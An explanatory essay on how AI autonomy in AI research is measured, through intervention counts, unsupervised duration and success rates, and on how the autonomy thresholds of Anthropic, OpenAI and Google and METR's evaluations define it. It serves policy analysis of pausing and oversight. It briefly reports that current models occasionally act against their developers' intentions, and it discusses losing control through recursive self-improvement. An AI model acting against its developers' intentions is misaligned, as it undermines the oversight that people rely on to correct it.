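# How often humans intervene, how long AI works unsupervised and how reliably it succeeds: measuring autonomy in AI research

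## What is being measured, and for what purpose?

Autonomy in AI research is the degree to which an AI system can do the work of developing AI without human help. Several proposals would slow or pause AI development once AI can do this work by itself, and such a rule would have to define "by itself". Developers and outside evaluators mostly use one of three measures: how often people step in, how long the system works before they do, and how often it succeeds on tasks of a given length. These are easy to confuse, partly because two of them are expressed in hours.

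Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a large model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a finer scheme from the research group Epoch AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Anthropic's model Claude now writes most of the company's code and runs experiments well once someone has set the goal. Humans still largely set the goals at both companies. Full automation of this work would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement.

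### Why tie a pause to it?

The worry is that people will lose control of a process that speeds itself up. Each model helps build the next, which is better at helping, and human review becomes the slowest part of the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Anthropic also warns that today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and that if models build their own successors, such faults could become more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two spent making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hopes the industry slows down, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its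 own work* (2026).

Slowing down and pausing are different proposals, though. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He wants speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. An immediate pause needs only a condition for ending it, while anyone who prefers to continue up to some point has to specify that point.

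Anthropic accepts that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Competing developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would want to check that the others had stopped. A rival might be able to check an AI's success rate on a stated kind of task with a stated amount of help, but not whether it "does research by itself". A *threshold* is a stated level of capability at which a developer or government has said it will act, for example by pausing.

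A rule can also avoid measuring autonomy altogether. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait that Anthropic will observe before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. Amodei said the delay could grow, but for now it is the same whether the model is a modest improvement or a dramatic one. This makes the rule easy to check, but it also means the wait doesn't get longer when the danger is greater.

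Where to put the trigger had become a practical question by late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra's evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra works at METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, but took no part in that project. Outsiders will struggle to settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

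The same difficulty arose over an earlier set of models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. That a developer and its reviewer can disagree about this after the fact suggests that the answer depends heavily on what exactly they are counting.

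### One task, four numbers

An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a code editor and a terminal, that takes many steps toward a goal. In a hypothetical example, a research engineer wants to change a training program so that a run can resume after a machine fails. The job would take a skilled person eight hours. The engineer gives it to an agent, which works alone for two hours and reports that it has finished. The engineer reads the result, notices that the program restarts with its data in the wrong order, and writes the agent a one-line correction. The agent fixes the problem within a few minutes. The lab makes ten such attempts, each from the same starting point and with one correction. Seven pass the tests the engineer wrote beforehand.

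| Figure | Question it answers | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours | How long would a skilled person need? | Human task time |
| Two hours | How long did the agent work without human input? | Unsupervised duration |
| One | How many times did a person step in? | Interventions per task |
| 70 percent | What share of attempts met the criteria? | Success rate |

*Human task time* is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. It measures the task's difficulty, not the agent's speed. The time depends on who does the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises reading its task lengths as the time for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. The engineer who wrote the training program might need only three hours.

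*Unsupervised duration* is the clock time for which an agent works without human input. If an engineer spots a fault one hour into a two-hour job and writes to the agent then, the longest unsupervised stretch is about one hour, though the total running time is still about two. Waiting also complicates the measurement, for example when the agent reports back while the engineer is at lunch. *HERA* (2026), a paper about an agent that measures quantum devices, therefore reports both active time, which excludes periods when the agent is idle, and wall-clock time, which includes them. Duration is also a problematic sign of ability because it can shrink as agents improve. A better model that finished the same two-hour job in thirty minutes would have a quarter of the unsupervised duration.

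An *intervention* is any human input that approves, corrects, redirects or rescues the agent's work between the assignment of a task and its end. *HERA* is stricter and counts practically any message the operator sends after granting autonomy, so even a question about progress would count. In a scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adapts from the OECD, a "human-in-the-loop" system proceeds only if a person approves, while a "human-on-the-loop" system acts unless a person stops it. Because approvals count as interventions, switching an agent from the first setting to the second could reduce the count from dozens to none without changing what the agent can do.

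*Intervention frequency* then needs a denominator: tasks, sessions, hours or steps. If each attempt in the example takes 100 steps, the engineer intervenes once per task, or 0.01 times per step. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "Autonomy Index" that subtracts the per-step figure from one:

Autonomy Index = 1 − (interventions ÷ steps) = 1 − (1 ÷ 100) = 0.99

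It is correct to say both that the agent is 99 percent autonomous by that index and that it needed a person in 100 percent of tasks, counting every task with at least one intervention.

Neither of them counts the assignment itself. An agent could complete every task without an intervention while people still chose all the tasks, which would be far from an AI system running a research programme. Splitting up the work can hide human involvement in the same way. If the engineer splits the eight-hour job into eight one-hour jobs and checks each result before assigning the next, the log may show no interventions, although a person has checked the work seven times.

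The *success rate* is the share of attempts that meet the task's criteria, and a *reliability bar* is the success rate that a threshold or measurement requires, such as 50, 80 or 99 percent. The agent in the example clears a bar of 50 percent but misses one of 80 percent, though ten attempts may be too few to establish this. METR defines an agent's *time horizon* as the human task time at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a chosen rate.

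A journalist could describe the same agent as handling eight-hour tasks, working alone for two hours, needing one correction or succeeding 70 percent of the time, and any of these could pass as a statement of its autonomy. It would be easy, but wrong, to conclude that the agent works for eight hours by itself. Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* says METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but METR's figure refers to tasks that would take a human expert that long. METR's page says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's article itself describes an incident in which Claude took about two hours to do what would normally be two to three days of work. The article also refers to tasks that models can "reliably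 complete", but states only in a footnote that this means 50 percent reliability.

News coverage of OpenAI's November figures shows a milder form of the problem. According to TechRadar's web headline for Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finish 46 percent of "multi-hour research tasks without human help". The hours are an estimate of how long the tasks would take a person, but a reader of the headline could just as easily think they are how long the agent worked alone.

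### Success with how much help?

The agent in the example has a 70 percent success rate when it gets one correction. Suppose the lab makes ten more attempts in which the engineer may not write anything, and four pass. It then makes another ten in which the engineer may step in as often as necessary, and nine pass. The success rate has risen from 40 to 90 percent with the same model, task and tests. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of help allowed.

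*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the "task completion rate under at most *k* interventions", or TCR@k, which is the proportion of tasks that an agent completes with no more than *k* interventions per task. The interventions in that paper are human approvals of actions that might break a security policy, but the metric also works for corrections. If *k* is the number of permitted corrections, the invented agent has a TCR@0 of 40 percent and a TCR@1 of 70 percent, and its completion rate with unlimited help is 90 percent.

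*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead fixes a success rate and looks for the least human involvement the agent needs to exceed it. For the agent in the example, one correction per attempt is enough to exceed 50 percent, but exceeding 80 percent takes more than one. No amount of help in these trials is enough for 99 percent. Requiring a higher success rate therefore also means allowing more help, unless the rule caps it.

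Companies differ on whether a task counts as a success if a person intervened. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded "without requiring corrections", as judged by another copy of Claude. In its September figures, OpenAI counts tasks as successes even when people intervened, and reports the intervention rate separately. The success rate in the example would be 70 percent by OpenAI's method but could be zero by Anthropic's, because all seven successes involved a correction.

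A score of zero would be too harsh. Four in ten attempts pass when the engineer does not intervene, so some of the corrections must have been unnecessary, perhaps because they concerned style that the tests would have accepted. People intervene because they are impatient or particular as well as because the agent is stuck, and an ordinary work log does not distinguish these reasons. Measuring what the agent can do alone therefore requires attempts without help. It is just as easy to overestimate the agent, since an engineer who never checks its work will record no interventions and a long unsupervised duration, whatever the quality of the result.

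A pause rule has to specify task length, number of corrections and success rate together, for example eight-hour tasks with at most one correction and seven successes in ten. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition indicates how long the tasks would take a human, but not how much direction the system may receive or how often it has to succeed.

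## What do existing thresholds say about autonomy?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for AI research, but their current texts give no figures for task length, success rate or permitted interventions. The thresholds describe either a job that AI could take over or faster AI progress. Anthropic did once test for autonomy with tasks of a stated length.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

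Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. One of its thresholds concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability of a model to survive, copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the benchmark for its early autonomy tests as "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", so the benchmark is based on human task time.

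In October 2024 Anthropic demoted this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt further testing, because it no longer thought that level of capability required stricter safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research. Anthropic would need stronger safeguards once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company, or could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. In March 2025 the company split these two criteria into separate levels.

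The entry-level threshold soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has no entry-level threshold. A model now crosses the AI research threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic thus raised the threshold from one junior employee to its entire research staff just as it was struggling to show that its models were below the old one. The new policy does have a separate category for heavily used AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage, which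 covers some of the same risk.

A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress would also cross the threshold. Anthropic has to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale normally grows 3 × 3 = 9 times per year, and doubling the rate would make it grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

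This condition is a poor guide to whether AI works by itself. A company could double its pace with agents that researchers correct every ten minutes, provided the agents do enough between corrections. Agents might also do most of the research without the company meeting the condition, for example if a chip shortage offset their contribution. Anthropic clarified in July that steady or slowing progress would not meet the condition, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

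Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop development. The company commits to delaying development only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or when all such competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It reasons that if one developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

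### OpenAI and Google

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High level when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The definition doesn't specify how often the researcher would have to correct the assistant.

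OpenAI's Critical level is fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to meet it. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's model o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Doubling the 2024 pace, as in Anthropic's threshold, would shorten the 20 weeks only to ten. The "several months" refers to how long the company keeps up the faster pace, not how long an agent works unsupervised.

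OpenAI's Critical thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities both include the phrase "without human intervention", but its Critical threshold for self-improvement does not. The first version of the framework had a single category, "Model Autonomy", for self-improvement, acting over long periods and self-replication. OpenAI separated them in 2025, partly because it tests for them differently. "Long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, is now only a research category, so it has no High or Critical threshold of its own.

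If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is the closest thing to a pause trigger in the three companies' frameworks. OpenAI's leadership decides, on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group and with oversight from a board committee.

A case from cybersecurity suggests that such a finding might not slow research much. In 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, GPT-6 Astra. It restricted Astra to more secure research environments in August, after preliminary evidence of such capabilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work OpenAI analysed, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Kahn reported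 that by early September OpenAI was releasing Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has one level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the first if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates, though Google gives no figure for this. A model reaches the second if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" most naturally means every team, so a single team whose work the model could not automate would keep it below the threshold. It could also mean at least one team, which would make the threshold much easier to reach.

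Google's first version of the framework, published in May 2024, listed autonomy as a separate risk domain, but the current version does not. Google also does not promise to stop developing a model that reaches either level. An unspecified "appropriate governance function" has to accept the remaining risk before external release or high-risk internal use, but further development requires only adequate security.

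### How much failure would "fully automate" allow?

The word "fully" seems to rule out human help, but it doesn't rule out failure. Human researchers make mistakes and abandon experiments, so an AI system could replace them without succeeding every time. Neither Anthropic nor Google specifies a minimum success rate, though their cost limits might impose one indirectly.

Suppose that each attempt at a task costs a tenth of what a person would cost, and that software can recognise a successful result for free. An agent with success rate *p* needs 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average, so each success costs 0.1 ÷ *p* times as much as the person. Anthropic's limit is a factor of five:

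0.1 ÷ *p* ≤ 5, so *p* ≥ 0.02

On these assumptions, an agent that succeeded 2 percent of the time would be cheap enough. If Google's "approximately comparable" cost means equal cost, the agent would need to succeed 10 percent of the time. Both figures are far below the usual reliability thresholds. The calculation does not hold if the agent makes the same mistake on every attempt, or if only a researcher can tell a good result from a bad one. In the second case, people would still be checking the work, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or Google would call that full automation.

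Anthropic's old phrase "entry-level" made this worse. A new researcher gets instructions and corrections from senior colleagues, so an agent that needed as much supervision would arguably have automated the job. A stricter reader could reply that "fully" rules out supervision. The job also changes over time. Once junior researchers hand their routine coding to agents, their job becomes whatever the agents can't do, so full automation of an entry-level job gets further away as the agents improve. A fixed list of tasks would avoid this problem.

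### Proposals from outside the companies

A 2026 post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, proposes that developers halt when the 50 percent time horizon in METR's tests passes two months (about 350 hours of human work at 40 hours a week), with an independent body as the judge. It mainly objects that OpenAI's Critical indicators would come too late, because a "superhuman" agent would already be better at AI research than the best people. It also criticises OpenAI for not defining "generational improvement" or "several months", and for evaluating itself. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators.

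The proposal specifies the human task time and the success rate but not the amount of help or the cost. To apply it, evaluators also need tasks long enough to detect a two-month horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill from Representative Lori Trahan, adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). New proposals in California include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs. Kahn reported that Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Each company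 can now decide for itself what "fully automate" means. Under a mandatory framework, a company and its regulator could disagree about whether development had to stop.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Developers also set themselves milestones, which don't trigger any safeguards. OpenAI announced two in the autumn of 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In March 2026 Pachocki described the intern as a system that could take on tasks that "would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The September definition is looser, requiring only that the tasks the system can do under human direction include some that take a few days. OpenAI used this definition and its own measurements to declare the goal reached.

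An agent that completed one such task in ten, with several corrections a day, would arguably satisfy the September wording. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that people intervened at least once in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need correction too. But because the goal specified no success rate and no limit on help, it is hard to see what evidence could have shown that OpenAI had missed it.

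The 2028 researcher is even less well defined. OpenAI has attached no task length or success rate to the goal. It expects the system to "work under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The Decoder describes a system of many agents that could independently tackle complex problems in fields from mathematics to politics, while Pachocki still wants people "in charge and setting the goals". Kahn, however, describes a system that could set its own research questions. People still largely choose the questions today, so a system that only answered them might meet Pachocki's description but not Kahn's.

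### What would prove METR wrong about Mythos 5?

METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, before its release, and judged it "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting multiple weeks. This judgment covers more of the necessary conditions than any of the company thresholds. It gives a rough project length, "fully" suggests that the AI must work without help, and "reliably" requires a high success rate, although METR doesn't specify the rate.

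Suppose an evaluator gives Mythos 5 twenty frontier projects that would each take a skilled researcher at least two working weeks (80 hours), and the model completes twelve without help. That is 60 percent, so METR was wrong if "reliably" means 50 percent. If it means 80 percent, METR was right, because the model would have needed sixteen successes. At 99 percent, it would have needed all twenty. Because METR wrote "likely", a contrary result would not show that its judgment was unreasonable at the time.

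Even with an agreed success rate, the length of the projects would still be undefined. A project that occupies five people for three weeks spans "multiple weeks", but it takes 5 × 3 × 40 = 600 hours of work, over seven times as much as the 80-hour projects in the example.

METR's evidence could not settle the question either. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a small set chosen to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but could not find one. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR's doubts came partly from the model's mistakes. It sometimes misinterpreted nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also relied on earlier trends and a small amount of information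 from Anthropic, and acknowledged that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information from the developer. These are sensible grounds for a provisional judgment, but METR's summary contains no success rate to compare with a threshold.

### Why are the numbers missing?

In the table, "blank" means that the text gives neither a figure nor a usable description.

| Text | Task length | Success rate | Permitted intervention | Cost | Who decides |
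|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, July 2026 | Blank | Blank | None, if "fully substitute" is literal; blank for acceleration | Up to five times human cost; blank for acceleration | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold, April 2025 | Blank | Blank | None, if "fully automated" is literal | Blank | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
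| Google's automation level, April 2026 | Blank | Blank | None, if "fully automate" is literal | Roughly human cost | An unspecified governance function |
| The two-month proposal, 2026 | Two months | 50 percent | Blank | Blank | An independent body |
| OpenAI's research intern, reached September 2026 | Includes tasks of a few days | Blank | "Under human direction", with no limit | Blank | OpenAI |
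| OpenAI's automated researcher, due March 2028 | Blank | Blank | "Under human supervision", with no limit | Blank | OpenAI |
| METR's judgment on Mythos 5, June 2026 | Multiple weeks | "Reliably", with no figure | None, if "fully" is literal | Blank | METR |

Anthropic has explained most fully why it is reluctant to use fixed tests. When it dropped them in October 2024, it argued that they might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about its evaluations, and that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It would rather have developers argue that their systems are safe, but it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

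Google gives a similar reason, saying that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It may also judge AI research capabilities by how much its own work has sped up, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. OpenAI doesn't explain the missing numbers in its framework, even though it only tracks capabilities in this way if it considers them measurable.

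METR's trouble with Mythos 5 supports Anthropic's point that tests go out of date. That is a reason not to name particular tests in advance, but a company could still name a success rate. For example, it could commit to acting when a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, without help, on work that would take a researcher two weeks, and let an evaluator choose the tasks nearer the time. Anthropic itself says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are easier to measure or that come earlier, with less demanding safeguards.

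## How often do people step in?

To apply a rule that an agent must work "without help", someone has to count the help. The software logs every message a person sends, but the messages differ greatly in what they reveal about the agent. The total also has to be converted to a rate before anyone can compare two agents or two years.

### Which messages count?

Suppose the engineer in the eight-hour example runs the agent on its most cautious settings. The log of one attempt might contain 30 clicks approving a file edit or command, two answers to the agent's questions, the correction about the order of the data, a new request to save progress more often, and a restart after the agent got stuck waiting for a machine that had gone offline. That makes 35 interventions, or two if only corrections and rescues count.

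Permission clicks are the most common interventions and the least informative, since an agent that has to ask before editing a file could usually have edited it without help. New requests show only that the engineer wanted something else. Answers to the agent's questions are harder to classify. The agent can't be expected to supply a password it doesn't have, but if it asks which of two methods to use, a better researcher might have worked that out alone. Corrections and restarts are the best evidence that the agent needed a person, although some corrections turn out to be unnecessary.

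Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19 percent, the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Claude assigned these reasons, and the list isn't exhaustive. Still, a simple count of interruptions would include the roughly one-fifth that seem to have had little to do with any failing of the agent.

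### Per what?

The table counts only corrections as interventions. It compares the original job with two invented variations, and seven in ten attempts pass in all three cases. The original job would take a person eight hours, and the agent works for two hours and needs one correction per attempt. In the first variation, a faster agent does the same job in half an hour and still needs one correction. In the second, the job would take a person 40 hours, and the agent works for ten hours and needs three corrections.

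| Corrections per | Original agent | Faster agent | Longer job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Successful attempt | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Hour of agent work | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Hour of human task time | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| *Share of attempts with none* | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

The faster agent needs four times as many corrections per hour of its own work as the original one, although it needs no more help with the job. On the longer job, corrections per attempt triple, but the agent does five times as much work, so the help it needs per hour of human task time falls by 40 percent. Someone could therefore make agents look more independent by reporting the last figure, or less independent by reporting the first.

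Counting per session is even worse, because a session is one continuous conversation with the agent and can include several jobs. If two engineers each assign four such jobs and correct the agent once per job, the one who uses a single session records four corrections per session, while the one who opens a new session for each job records one.

The share of attempts with no correction is zero in all three cases, so it can't show this kind of gradual improvement. But it is the closest measure of what "by itself" means, and nobody can improve it by making the agent slower or splitting its work into more steps. Evaluators would still have to keep task length fixed, since an agent will complete more one-hour tasks than forty-hour tasks without help.

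### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's February study used two sources of data from late 2025 to early 2026. One was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not reliably link these calls into sessions, so it judged each one separately. Claude classified the data from both sources because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting it by hand.

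The best-known result comes from Anthropic's own employees, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. To measure this, Anthropic had Claude sort the sessions into four levels of complexity and judge whether each had succeeded. The article doesn't give the success rates themselves, so they might have risen from 10 to 20 percent or from 40 to 80.

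Among users in general, those with more experience let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically more often, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 percent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent.

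Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each action beforehand rarely has a reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed at the start from those who gave up after ten.

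How often experienced users intervene compared with beginners depends almost entirely on whether approvals count as interventions. Suppose a turn contains 20 actions. A beginner who approves each one also interrupts 0.05 times on average, while an experienced user with automatic approval interrupts 0.09 times. The experienced user therefore intervenes over 99 percent less often than the beginner if approvals count, but 80 percent more often if they don't.

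In customers' own agents, 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that people can't practically approve every step of a long task, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The gap probably doesn't mean that agents need less help with complex tasks. Both percentages are probably too high, because in Anthropic's checks Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

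The agent also stops on its own. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the stops Anthropic examined, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 percent to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13 percent to clarify a vague request, 12 percent to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11 percent to seek approval.

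These questions make interventions an awkward measure of autonomy. An agent that guesses instead of asking will have a lower intervention count, but will sometimes guess wrong. A count that treats every answer as help would therefore make a more careful agent look less capable. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and regards this as a safety property, though it concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

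### OpenAI's researchers

Anthropic's figures mostly concern ordinary software work. In September 2026, OpenAI looked at its own research organisation, using "researcher" broadly to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent classified the tasks these people had given to coding agents between January and July by whether they succeeded and how long they would have taken a human. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, and more complex tasks needed more steering.

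OpenAI excluded tasks for which the classifier could not find a "ground truth outcome". It also dropped points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its chart of success over time, but the first exclusion matters more. It is usually easier to establish whether a training program restarts correctly than whether an experiment was worth running, so the remaining tasks are probably the more clear-cut ones. If researchers step in more often when nobody can define success in advance, the true share for research as a whole is higher than OpenAI's figure.

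The finding also covers only successful tasks, which makes it easy to misread. If an agent succeeds at 40 of 100 tasks of four to eight hours, 22 of them with help, then 45 percent of its successes needed no intervention, but it completed only 18 percent of the tasks alone. If a new model also completes 18 alone but makes better use of advice, so that 42 others succeed with help, the success rate rises from 40 to 60 percent and the share of successes with an intervention rises from 55 to 70 percent. By OpenAI's measure, the agent would seem more dependent on people, even though it does as much alone and more with help. OpenAI avoided this problem in November by reporting the share of tasks that agents completed without any intervention.

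Even so, the September finding is evidence that agents were not yet doing a day's research work alone. A person was involved in most of the successes, though "at least one" intervention could mean a single short reply or an afternoon of corrections.

### What else could make the count fall?

The models probably got better, but several other things could also have caused Anthropic's drop from 5.4 to 3.3.

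One possible explanation for the drop is that the tasks changed. Suppose that hard sessions take eight interventions on average and easy ones take two. If 57 percent of sessions are hard, the average is 5.4, and if 22 percent are hard, it is 3.3. Employees who started using Claude for more small jobs could therefore have caused the whole drop with no change in the model. Anthropic's doubled success rate doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the hardest tasks, while the average apparently covers all sessions. The available evidence suggests that tasks became harder, though it comes from a different product and a later period. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users giving OpenAI's Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Harder tasks would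 normally require more interventions, so if Claude's tasks also became harder, the drop would understate the improvement.

The effects of trust and the interface are difficult to separate. By December, Anthropic's employees had four more months of practice, and the company says it improves Claude Code daily. If the count included permission clicks, more automatic approval would immediately lower it. An average of 5.4 seems too low to include every click from people who approve each action, but the article's main text doesn't specify which inputs count. A new planning feature could also move several corrections to the start of a session, where they might look like part of the assignment.

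People may also have stopped checking. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so nobody could have watched all of it closely. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. An engineer running four agents will probably miss mistakes that someone watching one would catch, and each missed mistake lowers the count of interventions.

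Careless supervision should make results worse, but whether Anthropic's success figures are evidence against it depends on how Claude judged success. If a session with corrections could not count as a success, as in *When AI builds itself*, an employee who stopped correcting Claude would lower the intervention count and could also raise the success rate, so the two trends would not be independent evidence. Even under a different criterion, Claude may overlook the same errors as a distracted engineer.

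A company could sort out most of this with an experiment. Engineers would supervise an old and a new model on the same tasks through the same interface, without knowing which model they had, and independent experts would check the results. If the newer model still needed fewer corrections and its work was at least as good, the improvement would be real. Everyday usage data can't establish this, because the models, users, tasks and interfaces all change at once. Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

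### Disengagements in California

California already requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often they "disengaged" from autonomous mode. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the state counts a disengagement whenever the driver switches the mode off because the system failed or because safe driving required it. The count therefore leaves out interventions made for other reasons, such as a driver taking over to stop for lunch.

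Journalists and investors had little else to go on, so they used disengagements per mile to judge which company was ahead. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and the startup Aurora objected that it was not an accurate or relevant way to measure their technical progress, according to MacDailyNews' *Self-driving vehicle developers complain California test data may mislead* (2020), which reposts a Reuters story. An article from the law firm Fenwick quotes Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, as saying the metric doesn't "distinguish its performance from others" in the field.

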